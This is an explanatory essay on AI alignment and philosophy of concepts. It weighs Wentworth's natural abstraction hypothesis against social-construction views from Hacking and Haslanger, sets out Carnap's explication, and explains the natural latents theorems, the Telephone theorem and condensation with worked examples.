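# Natural abstractions or social constructions: can formal definitions capture objects, agency and human values?

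## The two views, and what a formal definition is for

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Some of this work is conceptual. A researcher who hopes to prove that a system will leave the objects around it intact, will not become an agent with its own goals, or will respect human values must first define "object", "agent" and "human values" in terms that a proof can use. A formal definition states, in mathematics or logic, the conditions under which something counts as an instance of a concept.

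Researchers disagree about whether formal definitions can capture everyday concepts. On one view, these concepts are natural abstractions, patterns in the world that almost any capable learner would come to use, and a good enough formula can capture them. On the other, communities create, maintain and argue over these concepts, so a formula may leave out or change the thing it names.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, ran into the difficulty when he tried to define "agent" mathematically. Economists and decision theorists standardly define an agent as a system that maximises expected utility. Such a system behaves as if it gave each outcome a score for how good it would be and a probability of happening, then chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. Coherence theorems support this definition. Roughly, if no sequence of trades can drain a trading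 system of money, the system must be an expected-utility maximiser.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth describes testing this on financial markets. Markets are extremely hard to exploit, so by the theorems they should have a utility function. Economists had already shown that even ideal markets need not have one. Suppose the traders in a market hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares between them, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they then swap Apple for Google might be one for one or two for one, depending on the trades in between, because those trades affect how wealth is divided among them. If traders who favor Apple came out richer, Apple's price is higher. A utility function over the traders' joint holdings would give the same rate regardless of the earlier trades. The theorems had tacitly assumed that preferences don't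 depend on past trades.

A researcher in this position can keep the formula and deny that a market is an agent, or count the market as agent-like and revise the formula. Wentworth chose to revise it, taking the mismatch as a strong hint that the mathematics was at fault. But if a revised formula does include markets, the theorem alone cannot show whether it captures what people meant by "agent" all along or defines a different concept under the same name.

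Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* describes three main options: a representation in the mind, an ability (such as telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about them), or an abstract meaning that different minds can grasp. Cognitive scientists mostly assume that concepts are mental representations, but nothing below depends on the choice. An abstraction is something more specific, a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what is useful for some predictions, as a city map does.

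Attempts to define ordinary concepts have a poor record. For centuries philosophers assumed that each concept has a definition, as "bachelor" means "unmarried man". They defined knowledge, for example, as "justified true belief". After Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, most philosophers accepted that this definition is wrong or at least incomplete, but dozens of papers later they have not agreed on a replacement. Psychologists also found that people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify them faster, which a list of necessary and sufficient conditions does not explain.

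History gives reason to doubt that a formula for "agent" will work, but researchers try anyway because people reason badly with the loose concept. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and deciding where to swim, yet their equations for it contain no goals or beliefs, and nobody knows how to get from the equations to the description. Alignment researchers use the term "deconfusion" for making a concept clear enough to reason with. Wentworth's model of success is Claude Shannon, who spent about ten years on information theory and produced exact versions of four or five important ideas. Wentworth expects the same to be possible for agency, and much of the disagreement is over his claim that "if it's understandable intuitively, it's going to be understandable mathematically."

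### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gave the reason for the optimism. The hypothesis has three parts, which Wentworth calls abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds everything that matters to things far away. "Far away" means causally distant, in space or in time. A gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. In a box of gas, collisions scramble the molecules' positions and speeds until the only facts about the starting arrangement that still help with prediction are the quantities that collisions conserve. Wentworth's broadest example is a sled on a hill. Billions of things might conceivably affect its speed, including the phase of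 the moon, but an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the ones people already use in ordinary thought and speech. To track a water bottle, for example, a person needs six numbers for its position and orientation and a few more for the lid, and "water bottle" is the word for the thing those numbers summarise. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth thinks abstractability and human-compatibility are questions for experiment, while theorems should help establish convergence. The later mathematics concerns natural latents, which are hidden variables that meet two statistical conditions.

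One part can be true while another is false. The success of physics is good evidence that the world has compact summaries, but it is no evidence that "justice" is among them. A commenter on Wentworth's post observed that the social sciences are a notable exception to the pattern in the sled example, and that human values look more like the subject matter of the social sciences than that of mechanics.

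Wentworth argues for human-compatibility and convergence from the way children learn words. There are 2 to the power of a million possible images of about a million bits, and a learner who began with every possible way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would need about that many labelled examples to settle on one. Babies need one or two, so they must start with a short list of things a word could mean, and natural abstractions would supply that list. The argument shows that the list is short but not where it comes from, since a brain that evolved to notice fruit would learn "apple" just as quickly, and all babies have that kind of brain.

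For anyone writing definitions, the most useful part of Wentworth's picture is the further claim that the space of natural abstractions is roughly discrete. People who live near the equator may have no concept of snow, and an alien indifferent to the surface of the Earth may have no concept of trees. Wentworth argues that needs and surroundings determine which abstractions a mind uses, but do not create a continuum of concepts each slightly different from "tree". If that is right, a definition only has to be approximately correct to identify a concept, because there are no very similar concepts to confuse it with. Wentworth's picture also accounts for the poor record of definitions, by treating them as proxies for concepts that the mind stores in some other form. When people first saw wood under a microscope and learned that it consists of cells, they did not conclude that they had been wrong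 to call the things trees.

Commenters doubted that concepts are discrete. One suggested that they should vary smoothly with small changes in a system's values, training and senses. Wentworth replied with a picture of points falling into six clumps. Different clustering methods will draw slightly different edges, and some will merge the clumps into three groups or two, but no method finds something halfway between six groups and one. That is a fair answer for typical cases of a concept, but it doesn't address the edges. The 2026 post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* is mainly concerned with the edges, because two minds can agree on every ordinary apple and still disagree once something searches hard for cases where they differ.

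Another commenter argued that a learner can recover an everyday human concept from the world only if the concept depends mostly on the thing it refers to and little on the history of the people who use it. "Tree" plausibly meets this condition. "Justice" may partly reflect game theory that any social creature would discover, but it also depends on human social instincts, which evolved over a long time and partly by chance.

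The hypothesis resembles the older philosophical doctrine of natural kinds, which holds that some categories, such as gold or the electron, correspond to divisions in nature and do not depend on human convention. The two differ over artefacts. Philosophers dispute whether cars can form a natural kind, but cars pass Wentworth's test as easily as trees do, because it requires only that a compact summary exists that many learners would use.

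The same commenter who contrasted trees with justice noted that an arbitrary concept becomes natural, in Wentworth's sense, once enough influential people act on it, because an observer then needs it to predict what happens far away. Wentworth agreed. Money is the obvious example, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* includes it, along with promises, apples and chairs, among the concepts that visiting aliens would pick up if they studied Earth. So a concept can be a natural abstraction for learners who observe a society even if it exists only because of that society.

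### Social construction

The philosopher Ian Hacking rarely found the phrase "social construction" useful and thought it obscure and overworked. In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) advises readers to ask what the point of using the phrase is before trying to define it. People usually call something a social construction when everyone takes it for granted and it seems inevitable. They argue that it need not have existed, or need not be as it is, because the events and institutions that shaped it could have been different. Many also argue that it is bad and that the world would be better without it, but Hacking treats these as further claims that a constructionist need not make.

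This explains why, as Hacking remarks, nobody writes a book on the social construction of money or the Federal Reserve, though he lists books on the social construction of danger, emotions, quarks and Zulu nationalism. Everyone already knows that people set up money and the Federal Reserve, and the claim is worth making only about something that is taken for a fact of nature.

A claim of social construction can be about an object or about the idea of it, and Hacking separates the two. His example is a book on the social construction of women refugees. The book is about the classification "woman refugee" as a kind of person, which came out of legislation, court decisions, social work and immigration offices, and might have been drawn differently. That society is responsible for women becoming refugees is obvious, because war and threats drive them from their homes. The idea and the object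 can also interact. A woman who must fit the classification to stay in Canada learns which characteristics to show, and may in time become the sort of person it describes. Hacking calls this effect looping.

Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, distinguished two ways an object can be socially constructed. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kinds of Social Construction* (2014), a thing is *causally* constructed as an F if social factors play a significant part in causing the features that make it count as an F. It is *constitutively* constructed as an F if what an F is can't be defined without mentioning social relations. Her examples of constitutive construction are wives, professors, landlords, presidents and nation-states.

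These distinctions have different consequences for formal definitions, and arguments about formalisation go wrong when people confuse them. Causal construction doesn't stop a formal definition from working. Fashion and custom cause people to have tattoos, but a tattoo can be defined as ink under the skin, without mentioning customs. With constitutive construction, the definition has to include the social relations that make something what it is. A formula for "landlord" that refers only to the movements of bodies and keys must fail, however well it fits today's landlords, because a change in property law could mean that none of them were landlords any more, even with every body and key in the same place. The formula could still succeed if it included the social relations, which mathematics can represent without difficulty. Problems arise when the person writing the definition doesn't realise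 that these relations belong in it.

Haslanger thinks this is a common mistake, because some social categories lie so close to a physical difference that people confuse the two. Her example is infirmity and disability. An infirmity is a condition of the body. "Disabled", in the sense that qualifies someone for a parking permit or help at school, is a social designation with rights attached. A definition of disability built on bodily measurements might be exact and easy to apply and still define infirmity instead.

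The construction of an *idea* raises a different problem. If a community could reasonably have drawn a classification elsewhere, a formula that fits it perfectly records that community's choice. Whether this counts against the formula depends on its purpose. Haslanger's course handout warns against the genetic fallacy, because an idea with a disreputable origin may still be good and should be judged on its merits. The concept of temperature has a social history that includes instrument makers and rival scales, but it still summarises gases well.

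Haslanger also describes a position close to Wentworth's, that of the "idea determinist". According to *The Debunking Project and Feminism in Metaphysics* (2015), a Middlebury College course blog, the idea determinist thinks our understanding of a domain is stable because the world's stable structure keeps it so, while the "idea constructionist" looks to the dynamics of classification. Haslanger objects that Hacking leaves out justification. She wants to know which norms make a classification scheme a good one to have, and she can't learn that from a history of how people came by it.

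Socially constructed things can still be real, as a landlord's power to evict is. Hacking admits in *Taking Bad Arguments Seriously* that people feel a tension between "real" and "constructed", and uses schizophrenia as the test case. Critics who call schizophrenia a construction claim that psychiatry and society shape how its symptoms are organised and expressed, without denying that the patients are in a terrible state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* describes a form of constructionism on which race and gender are real categories that arise from social and conceptual practice. Haslanger holds a view of this kind, and Filosofisk supplement's *Sally Haslanger and Metaphysical Realism* presents her as both a realist and a constructionist.

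A researcher can therefore accept that a concept is constructed and still ask for an accurate definition of it. *Social Ontology* (Epstein, 2025) separates theories of how social construction works from theories of what it produces. A formal definition of "money" or "promise" belongs to the second group. It may be correct at a given time and place, but it is uncertain how well it applies to others.

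### When a formula captures a concept

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, gave the most detailed account of how to replace a loose concept with an exact one, a procedure he called explication. One first clarifies informally which use of the word is meant, then replaces that concept with an exact one for certain purposes. Brun (2016) describes this as re-engineering a concept to advance theory, and gives the example of mineralogists. Where other people just say that a stone is hard, mineralogists use the Mohs scale, on which one mineral is harder than another if it scratches it.

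Carnap set four tests for the new concept. It should be *similar* to the old one, so that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one. It should be *exact*, with explicit rules for its use. It should be *fruitful*, meaning that many general laws or theorems hold of it. It should also be *simple*, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes that simplicity only matters when candidates do equally well on the other three tests.

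Similarity still allows a formal definition to depart from everyday usage. In Carnap's example, everyday speech once counted whales as fish, but zoologists defined a narrower class that excludes them. Carnap thought the zoologists were right because many more general truths hold of the narrower class. An economist could defend the expected-utility formula against the counterexample of markets in the same way. The formula is exact and simple and has a rich body of theorems, so perhaps markets should be excluded from the class of agents, as whales were from the class of fish.

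P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, objected that this changes the subject. Someone puzzled about knowledge or responsibility is puzzled about the concept they already have, so an exact substitute does not resolve the puzzle. Strawson compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that special jobs call for special tools.

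This does not answer the objection, since Strawson asked whether the special tool does *this* job. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, found Carnap's response inadequate but concluded that explication is the right method for formal philosophy and offered a better defence of it. Pinder, in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that the usual reading is unfair to Strawson and that existing replies do not defeat his critique.

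Strawson is right that an exact concept does not answer the original question by itself, but in alignment, at least, people can check whether a formal result applies to that question. The questions come in ordinary words, such as whether a certain system will start acting against its owners. A theorem about a formula bears on that question only if the formula and the ordinary concept agree in the cases the question is about. Checking this against the market turned up a case where a formula and a considered judgement disagreed, and Wentworth learned from it that the theorems relied on a hidden assumption.

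The reply works only if there are considered judgements to check a definition against. There are plenty for "object" and "agent". But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether an act was just. A contestable concept like justice has no settled usage for a formula to match, and a researcher who uses one side's judgements as the data is siding with them in the dispute.

Haslanger defines a concept by asking what purposes it serves, or ought to serve, and then which concept would serve them best, so her approach does not depend on settled usage. She calls such a project ameliorative. Her definitions of gender and race, for example, are in terms of people's positions in a social hierarchy. They are meant to help people who want to understand injustice and end it, rather than to capture what speakers have in mind when they say "woman" or "white", so a mismatch with common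 usage is not by itself an objection. One drawback is that a definition could serve a political aim well and still misdescribe the social world, so usefulness cannot be the only test. Another is that somebody must choose the purpose. A formula for "human values" that its inventor prefers because it is easy to compute is also a proposal about which concept to have, and the inventor should defend it as one.

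This discussion suggests a standard for "capture". A formula captures a concept, for a stated purpose, if it agrees with competent users wherever they are confident and the purpose depends on the answer, including in cases nobody had considered when the formula was written. It may depart from their judgments only where the purpose provides a reason, as zoology did for whales. A formula that departs without such a reason replaces the concept. The replacement may still be well worth having, provided nobody treats conclusions about it as conclusions about the original. Writers on fairness in machine learning call this mistake the formalism trap: treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept.

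Wentworth would also test a definition by the theorems it yields, and here the two views differ on method. When physicists found that force equals mass times acceleration, the neatness of the relation was itself a sign that they had the right three concepts. Wentworth says in the AXRP interview that theorems about a wrong definition have to assume a lot and yield little. Carnap counts fruitfulness as a merit of the new concept, while Wentworth treats it as evidence that the definition captures the old one. That inference is sound if the old concept was a natural abstraction, since the fruitful concept and the intended one are then probably the same. Otherwise, the theorems may be excellent but describe a different concept from the one intended.

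### Predictions that could fail

A change in American property law shows how easily both views can explain an awkward fact. The law once gave landowners all the space above their land, without limit. After aeroplanes arrived, it changed so that owners could not forbid flights overhead. A commenter on Wentworth's post read this as people reshaping a concept to fit what they wanted, which now included fast travel. Wentworth read it as people correcting a bad definition of a concept that had not changed. Both readings fit, so the episode is evidence for neither view. Testing the views requires stating in advance what each predicts.

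If a concept such as "agent" is a natural abstraction, researchers who start from different places should arrive at equivalent or nearly equivalent definitions. Repairing a definition after a counterexample should make it more general rather than add exceptions. A learner that has never met the word, or any text by people who use it, should still develop an internal variable that matches the concept. Several rival formulas, each fruitful and none reducible to the others, would count against the hypothesis. They would count less against a weaker version, proposed by the commenter who had pointed to the social sciences, in which the world has a manageable number of useful abstractions but no single best one. The weaker version also gives less assurance that a person and a machine will share a concept, since each could settle on a different good one.

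If social practice makes a concept, what the concept correctly applies to should change when the practice changes, even if the physical facts stay the same. A formula that leaves out the social relations should then start to misclassify cases. Learners that draw on different communities should draw the concept's boundary in different places, and if the concept is contestable, people should keep disagreeing about it even after they agree on the facts. A constructionist view of a concept would be hard to defend if a learner with no access to the practice found the same boundary, or if one formula without social terms kept working across societies whose institutions have little in common.

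Some seemingly decisive findings do not distinguish between the two views. Language models would be expected to acquire the concept of money on either view, because they learn from people who use money. *An Ontology of Representations*, a 2026 essay, extends this point to physical concepts, suggesting that AI systems may be converging on the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories. Their agreement would then reveal little about how nature itself divides. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* also accepts that learners converge and attributes this to similar pressures and similar data, which leaves open what happens when the architecture or the training changes. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to vary the learner while holding the world fixed, or vary the social practice while holding the physical facts fixed. The answer may well differ from one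 concept to the next.

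## Proving that two learners must share a concept

Two learners can make the same predictions while thinking in quite different terms. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this point about scientific theories in 1975. It is a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis because matching predictions don't guarantee shared concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out which concepts avoid this problem.

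In Wentworth and Lorell's setting, two learners, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. Both models cover two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be readings from two instruments or the two halves of a photograph, and both assign the same probability to every combination of values. Each model also contains a latent variable, a quantity that neither learner observes directly but that explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. The question is when Alice can be certain, without inspecting Bob's model, that her latent variable is a function of his, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

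Alice often can't be certain. Suppose (this example is not in the paper) that X₁ and X₂ are fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that they match 90% of the time. Alice explains this with a hidden bit that X₁ and X₂ each copy with an error rate of about 5%. Bob thinks there is no hidden bit and that X₂ copies X₁ with an error rate of 10%. No number of observations of the two bits could show which of them is right. But Bob's latent variable, X₁ itself, does not determine Alice's hidden bit, because the two differ about 5% of the time.

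### Mediation and redundancy

The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a die of unknown bias. A run of sixes makes another six more likely, since it suggests a loaded die, but someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another. The bias mediates between the rolls, meaning that it accounts for all the information they share. The paper requires both Alice's and Bob's latent variables to mediate, on the grounds that people who build such models normally want a latent variable to account for all the correlation.

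A latent variable satisfies *redundancy* if either observable is enough to work it out. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that, with probability 1,

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

If the observables are small patches of a picture of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant to the extent that each patch alone reveals it.

Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also define approximate versions, with errors measured in bits. The entropy of a variable, H(Y), is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find its value, and H(Y | X) is the number still needed by someone who knows X. Redundancy holds to within ε if H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most ε. For mediation, they measure how far the true distribution is from one that satisfies the equation exactly, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With two observables, this equals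 I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the number of bits that X₁ still reveals about X₂ when Λ is already known.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both conditions. The conditions are in tension. A complete record of X₁ always mediates but usually contains details that can't be recovered from X₂, while a constant is always redundant but explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

Both conditions hold exactly in a very simple case, which again is not one of the paper's own examples. Let a, b and c be independent fair bits, and let X₁ = (a, b) and X₂ = (a, c). Then a is a natural latent. It is redundant because each observable contains it. Given a, only b is left unknown in X₁ and only c in X₂, so X₁ and X₂ are independent.

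### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

By Theorem 1 of the paper, if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

The exact version has a short proof. Given any value λ that Λ can take, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too, since each depends on only one of them. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′. For any value v, let p be the probability that Λ′ = v, given λ. This is the probability that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal v, which by independence is p × p. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1. Since this holds for every v, Λ′ has only one possible value given λ.

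The approximate version works in much the same way. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors for the two observables, and ε the mediation error. Suppose Λ left a lot of uncertainty about Λ′. X₁ would remove nearly all of it, so X₁ would carry plenty of information about Λ′ beyond what Λ provides. But X₂ nearly fixes Λ′ as well, so X₁ would also carry information about X₂ beyond what Λ provides, and approximate mediation leaves little room for that. Adding up the errors gives

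H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε + ε₁ + ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times to get a first batch, X₁, and another 1,000 times to get a second, X₂. The median of each batch is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair.

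The paper puts the redundancy error at about 0.058 bits and gives a rough check. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first batch's median only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. There is about a 6% chance of that, and the doubt is then around one bit. Theorem 1 counts the redundancy error twice, so it guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. Direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still useful.

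The median is redundant but mediates poorly. Someone who knows only that most flips in the first batch were heads can still learn a lot about the second by finding out whether there were 510 heads or 950. The bias mediates well but isn't perfectly redundant, since no finite number of flips reveals it to every decimal place. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500. Measuring the redundancy error in bits, however, requires rounding the bias first. With coarser rounding, the two batches give the same rounded value more often, but that value accounts for less of the correlation between them.

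A natural latent is redundant, so Theorem 1 implies that every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It also mediates, so it determines every other redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in how they label the same information.

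### What Alice can guarantee

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. By Theorem 2, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half is Theorem 1 with Bob's latent variable as the mediator. The "only if" half depends on Bob being free to use X₁ itself as his latent variable, as he did with the two bits. X₁ mediates trivially, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn more about it from X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, her latent variable must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so hers must be a function of X₂ too. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

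This half of the theorem relies on a strange learner, one that uses a raw photograph as its "concept" and so hasn't summarised anything. If Bob had to use something compact, or something a realistic learning process could find, a weaker condition on Alice's side might be enough. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that theirs are the most general conditions "absent further constraints". So learners may well share a concept that fails the test, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

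The "if" half supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it guarantees only that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's and that some rule extracts it. In the earlier example, X₁ = (a, b), X₂ = (a, c), and Alice's natural latent is a. Suppose Bob's latent consists of two bits, one recording whether a and b differ and the other recording b. Together these bits determine both a and b, so they mediate, and they determine Alice's latent, as the theorem requires. But neither bit alone carries any information about a, so someone who examined Bob's model one bit at a time would conclude that he had no such concept. The rule for extracting a might be complicated, and Bob might never use it.

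### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. The two bits that match 90% of the time share about 0.53 bits of information but have no exact natural latent. Redundancy would require f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) in every case that can occur, and all four combinations can occur. Since X₁ = 0 can occur with either value of X₂, f₂ must give the same result for both values, and f₁ must do so for the same reason. Any redundant latent is therefore a constant, which leaves all 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained.

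Allowing approximation doesn't help much. If X₁ is the latent variable, it mediates perfectly, but someone who sees only X₂ is left with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly half of its one bit. Alice's hidden bit spreads the error more evenly, leaving about 0.30 bits of uncertainty for someone who sees only X₁ or only X₂. A strong correlation is therefore not enough. In many ordinary correlations, such as the one between the heights of parents and their children, each variable gives some information about the other but nothing is exactly common to both.

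Wentworth and Lorell state that, in general, an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables X₁ and X₂ satisfy a deterministic constraint, meaning some f₁(X₁) always equals some f₂(X₂), and are independent given that shared value. In the three-bit example, the constraint is that the first bit of X₁ always equals the first bit of X₂.

Temperature is the main physical example. Take a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container, and let the observables be the detailed states of separate chunks, each small compared with the container but still holding a huge number of molecules. Any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and all the chunks give nearly the same estimate, so temperature is approximately redundant. Collisions scramble all other information, so chunks that are not too close together are approximately independent given the temperature, which means mediation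 holds too.

According to Wentworth's *The Plan – 2025 Update*, what an observer can predict about a gas depends very little on who the observer is. Even a superintelligence or an alien would have some uncertainty about the molecules' velocities. Every collision multiplies that uncertainty, so they would soon know only the same few conserved quantities as a human observer.

This is the best case for the hypothesis, and a strong one, but it is still a physical argument that the conditions should hold. Wentworth and Lorell present it as intuition and do not calculate the errors, although they do for the coin. The argument also depends on chunks of a suitable size, because you can infer almost nothing about the temperature from a single molecule's speed.

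The same difficulty is worse for everyday things. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant over atoms. A paw or an ear is usually enough, as is any tissue containing DNA if the observer can read DNA. Relaxing the condition to require only that the latent variable can still be inferred after any one part is removed would make it too easy to satisfy, since a dog remains recognisable after losing far more than one atom. The right condition for "dog" presumably lies in between, and the 2025 theorems don't supply it.

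### What the theorems assume and leave open

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. As stated, it allows for error only in mediation and redundancy, but two learners with limited data will rarely agree exactly. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same two observables, and the next section discusses how much depends on that choice.

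Bob's latent variable must also mediate, which is reasonable to assume if he predicts well through a bottleneck. Suppose he looks at X₁, keeps a summary, and predicts X₂ from the summary as accurately as anyone could from the whole of X₁. Then X₁ adds no information about X₂ beyond the summary, so the summary mediates and Theorem 1 applies. The theorem doesn't cover a learner that predicts X₂ badly, because its summary may omit part of the natural latent.

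Neither theorem shows that minds will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect that they will. A system that predicts some observables from others, and can pass only limited information from one stage to the next, should tend to keep the smallest variable that is enough for the prediction. A system that has to keep working when individual inputs are lost should tend to track what many inputs have in common. Both suggestions are plausible, but they are unproven claims about how learning works, and the theorems cover only two finished models, not the process of learning them. Wentworth and Lorell also mention signs of convergence in trained neural networks, which are separate evidence.

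The theorems also don't show that human concepts are natural latents. There is a good physical argument that temperature is one. For "tree" or "agent", someone would have to specify the observables, check both conditions and show that the resulting variable is what people mean by the word. The paper suggests that people who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and name them, but acknowledges that they would still have to find out which words go with which latents. Two communities could each have all the information in the other's latent variables and still disagree about which variable to call "justice".

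The theorems also don't depend on whether a concept is socially constructed. Let X₁ and X₂ be the traffic on two distant streets in the same country. An observer can easily tell from either street which side of the road people drive on, and this explains why the two streets match. The side people drive on could easily be a natural latent for X₁ and X₂, although it exists purely by convention and a government could change it overnight. If so, Theorem 2 would apply to it as it does to temperature.

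Wentworth's 2025 update calls natural latents a "foothold" and lists what is still missing. The theory explains a fair amount about which information a high-level description should contain, but much less about how to represent that information. It might identify the variables that belong in the laws of a gas or a circuit, but not the laws themselves. A formal definition of a concept requires at least the representation, because a definition has to express its content in some particular form.

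### The Telephone theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), an earlier result, approaches convergence through distance. It is named after the game in which a message gets garbled as players whisper it along a line. Wentworth models physical influence as a chain of variables, M₀ → M₁ → M₂ and so on, in which each variable depends only on the one before it. For example, M₀ might be the temperature of a toaster, and the later variables might describe successive layers of air between the toaster and a thermometer.

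The information that Mₙ carries about M₀ can only fall as n increases, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has nearly levelled off, each further step loses almost nothing, so information either gets through the later steps almost perfectly or eventually disappears. Wentworth then shows that perfect transmission requires functions such that fₙ(Mₙ) always equals fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), and that these must carry all of the information about M₀. In a sealed box of gas, for instance, the energy at one moment equals the energy at the next.

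The constraint can be approximate at every finite stage. Wentworth gives the example of cutting two pieces of string to match an original, throwing the original away, cutting two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds a small random error, so no piece exactly matches its parent. But each generation has twice as many pieces as the last, so their average changes less and less. In the limit, the average estimates the original length as well as a single direct copy does.

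The theorem doesn't establish that the world has compact summaries, which is the first part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states the central step for variables with finitely many values. M₁ and M₂ carry equal information about M₀ exactly when any two values of M₁ and M₂ that can occur together imply the same probabilities for M₀. So fₙ(Mₙ) is the probability distribution of M₀ given Mₙ. This summary may be a single number, like energy, but if every layer copies the previous one perfectly, it is as large as the original message.

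In a comment on Wentworth's post, Lang called the mathematics "pretty tautological". Keeping the probabilities of M₀ is enough to predict M₀, and in the long run these probabilities stop changing. Lang also pointed out that the prediction target, M₀, stays the same throughout. A useful abstraction should help predict many distant things, but the theorem doesn't show that one summary will work for all of them.

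Wentworth hoped to say more about the form of these summaries. In practice they often seemed to fit the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve and the standard distribution of molecular speeds in a gas. Each one is as spread out as possible given the averages of a few chosen quantities, which is why physicists call them maximum-entropy distributions. If natural abstractions always took this form, the chosen quantities would give a list of the variables that matter.

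Wentworth generalised an existing theorem in this direction, to systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a small summary of such a system captures everything relevant to its unknown parameters, then the system, apart from a few exceptional variables, has the exponential form. But the theorem assumes that a small summary exists and doesn't prove it. Wentworth conjectured a link between the maximum-entropy form and redundant information that would have closed this gap. By 2023 the intended proof had turned out to be wrong, and Wentworth had no other evidence for the conjecture as stated.

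Natural latents keep the useful part of the Telephone theorem. In Wentworth's 2025 account, information that travels far must be approximately conserved, so it is redundant, meaning an observer can recover it at many times and places. If it also mediates between those times and places, it is all the information that travels.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* reaches a similar conclusion from the problem of organising information so that people can use it. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions all at once. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it bears on, and the clerk must fetch every notebook that has a relevant tag. The goal is to keep the total amount of text fetched small. If two notebooks repeat the same fact, the clerk fetches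 it twice for a visitor who needs both. Putting the fact in its own notebook, tagged with only the questions it helps to answer, avoids this repetition. The notebooks represent latent variables, or concepts.

This differs from ordinary data compression, which minimises total length and may produce output nobody can read without unpacking all of it. Compression lacks what Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) calls "local relevance", meaning that small parts of the stored information are enough to answer typical questions.

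Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Storing each word separately takes two bits per word, so answering a question about the first two words takes four bits. Together those words contain only three bits, because they share a topic. Storing the topic once, in a notebook with tags for all three words, and then one more bit for each word lets every question be answered with the minimum number of bits. If the topic's notebook has tags for only the second and third words, the question about the first two takes four bits again.

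The topic is also an exact natural latent over the three words, since any word reveals it and the words are independent given it. Unlike a natural latent, a condensation can represent information that only some of the observables share. If two of three observables share a bit and the third is unrelated, the bit is not a natural latent over all three, because the third doesn't reveal it. A condensation puts the bit in a notebook with two tags, one for each observable that shares it.

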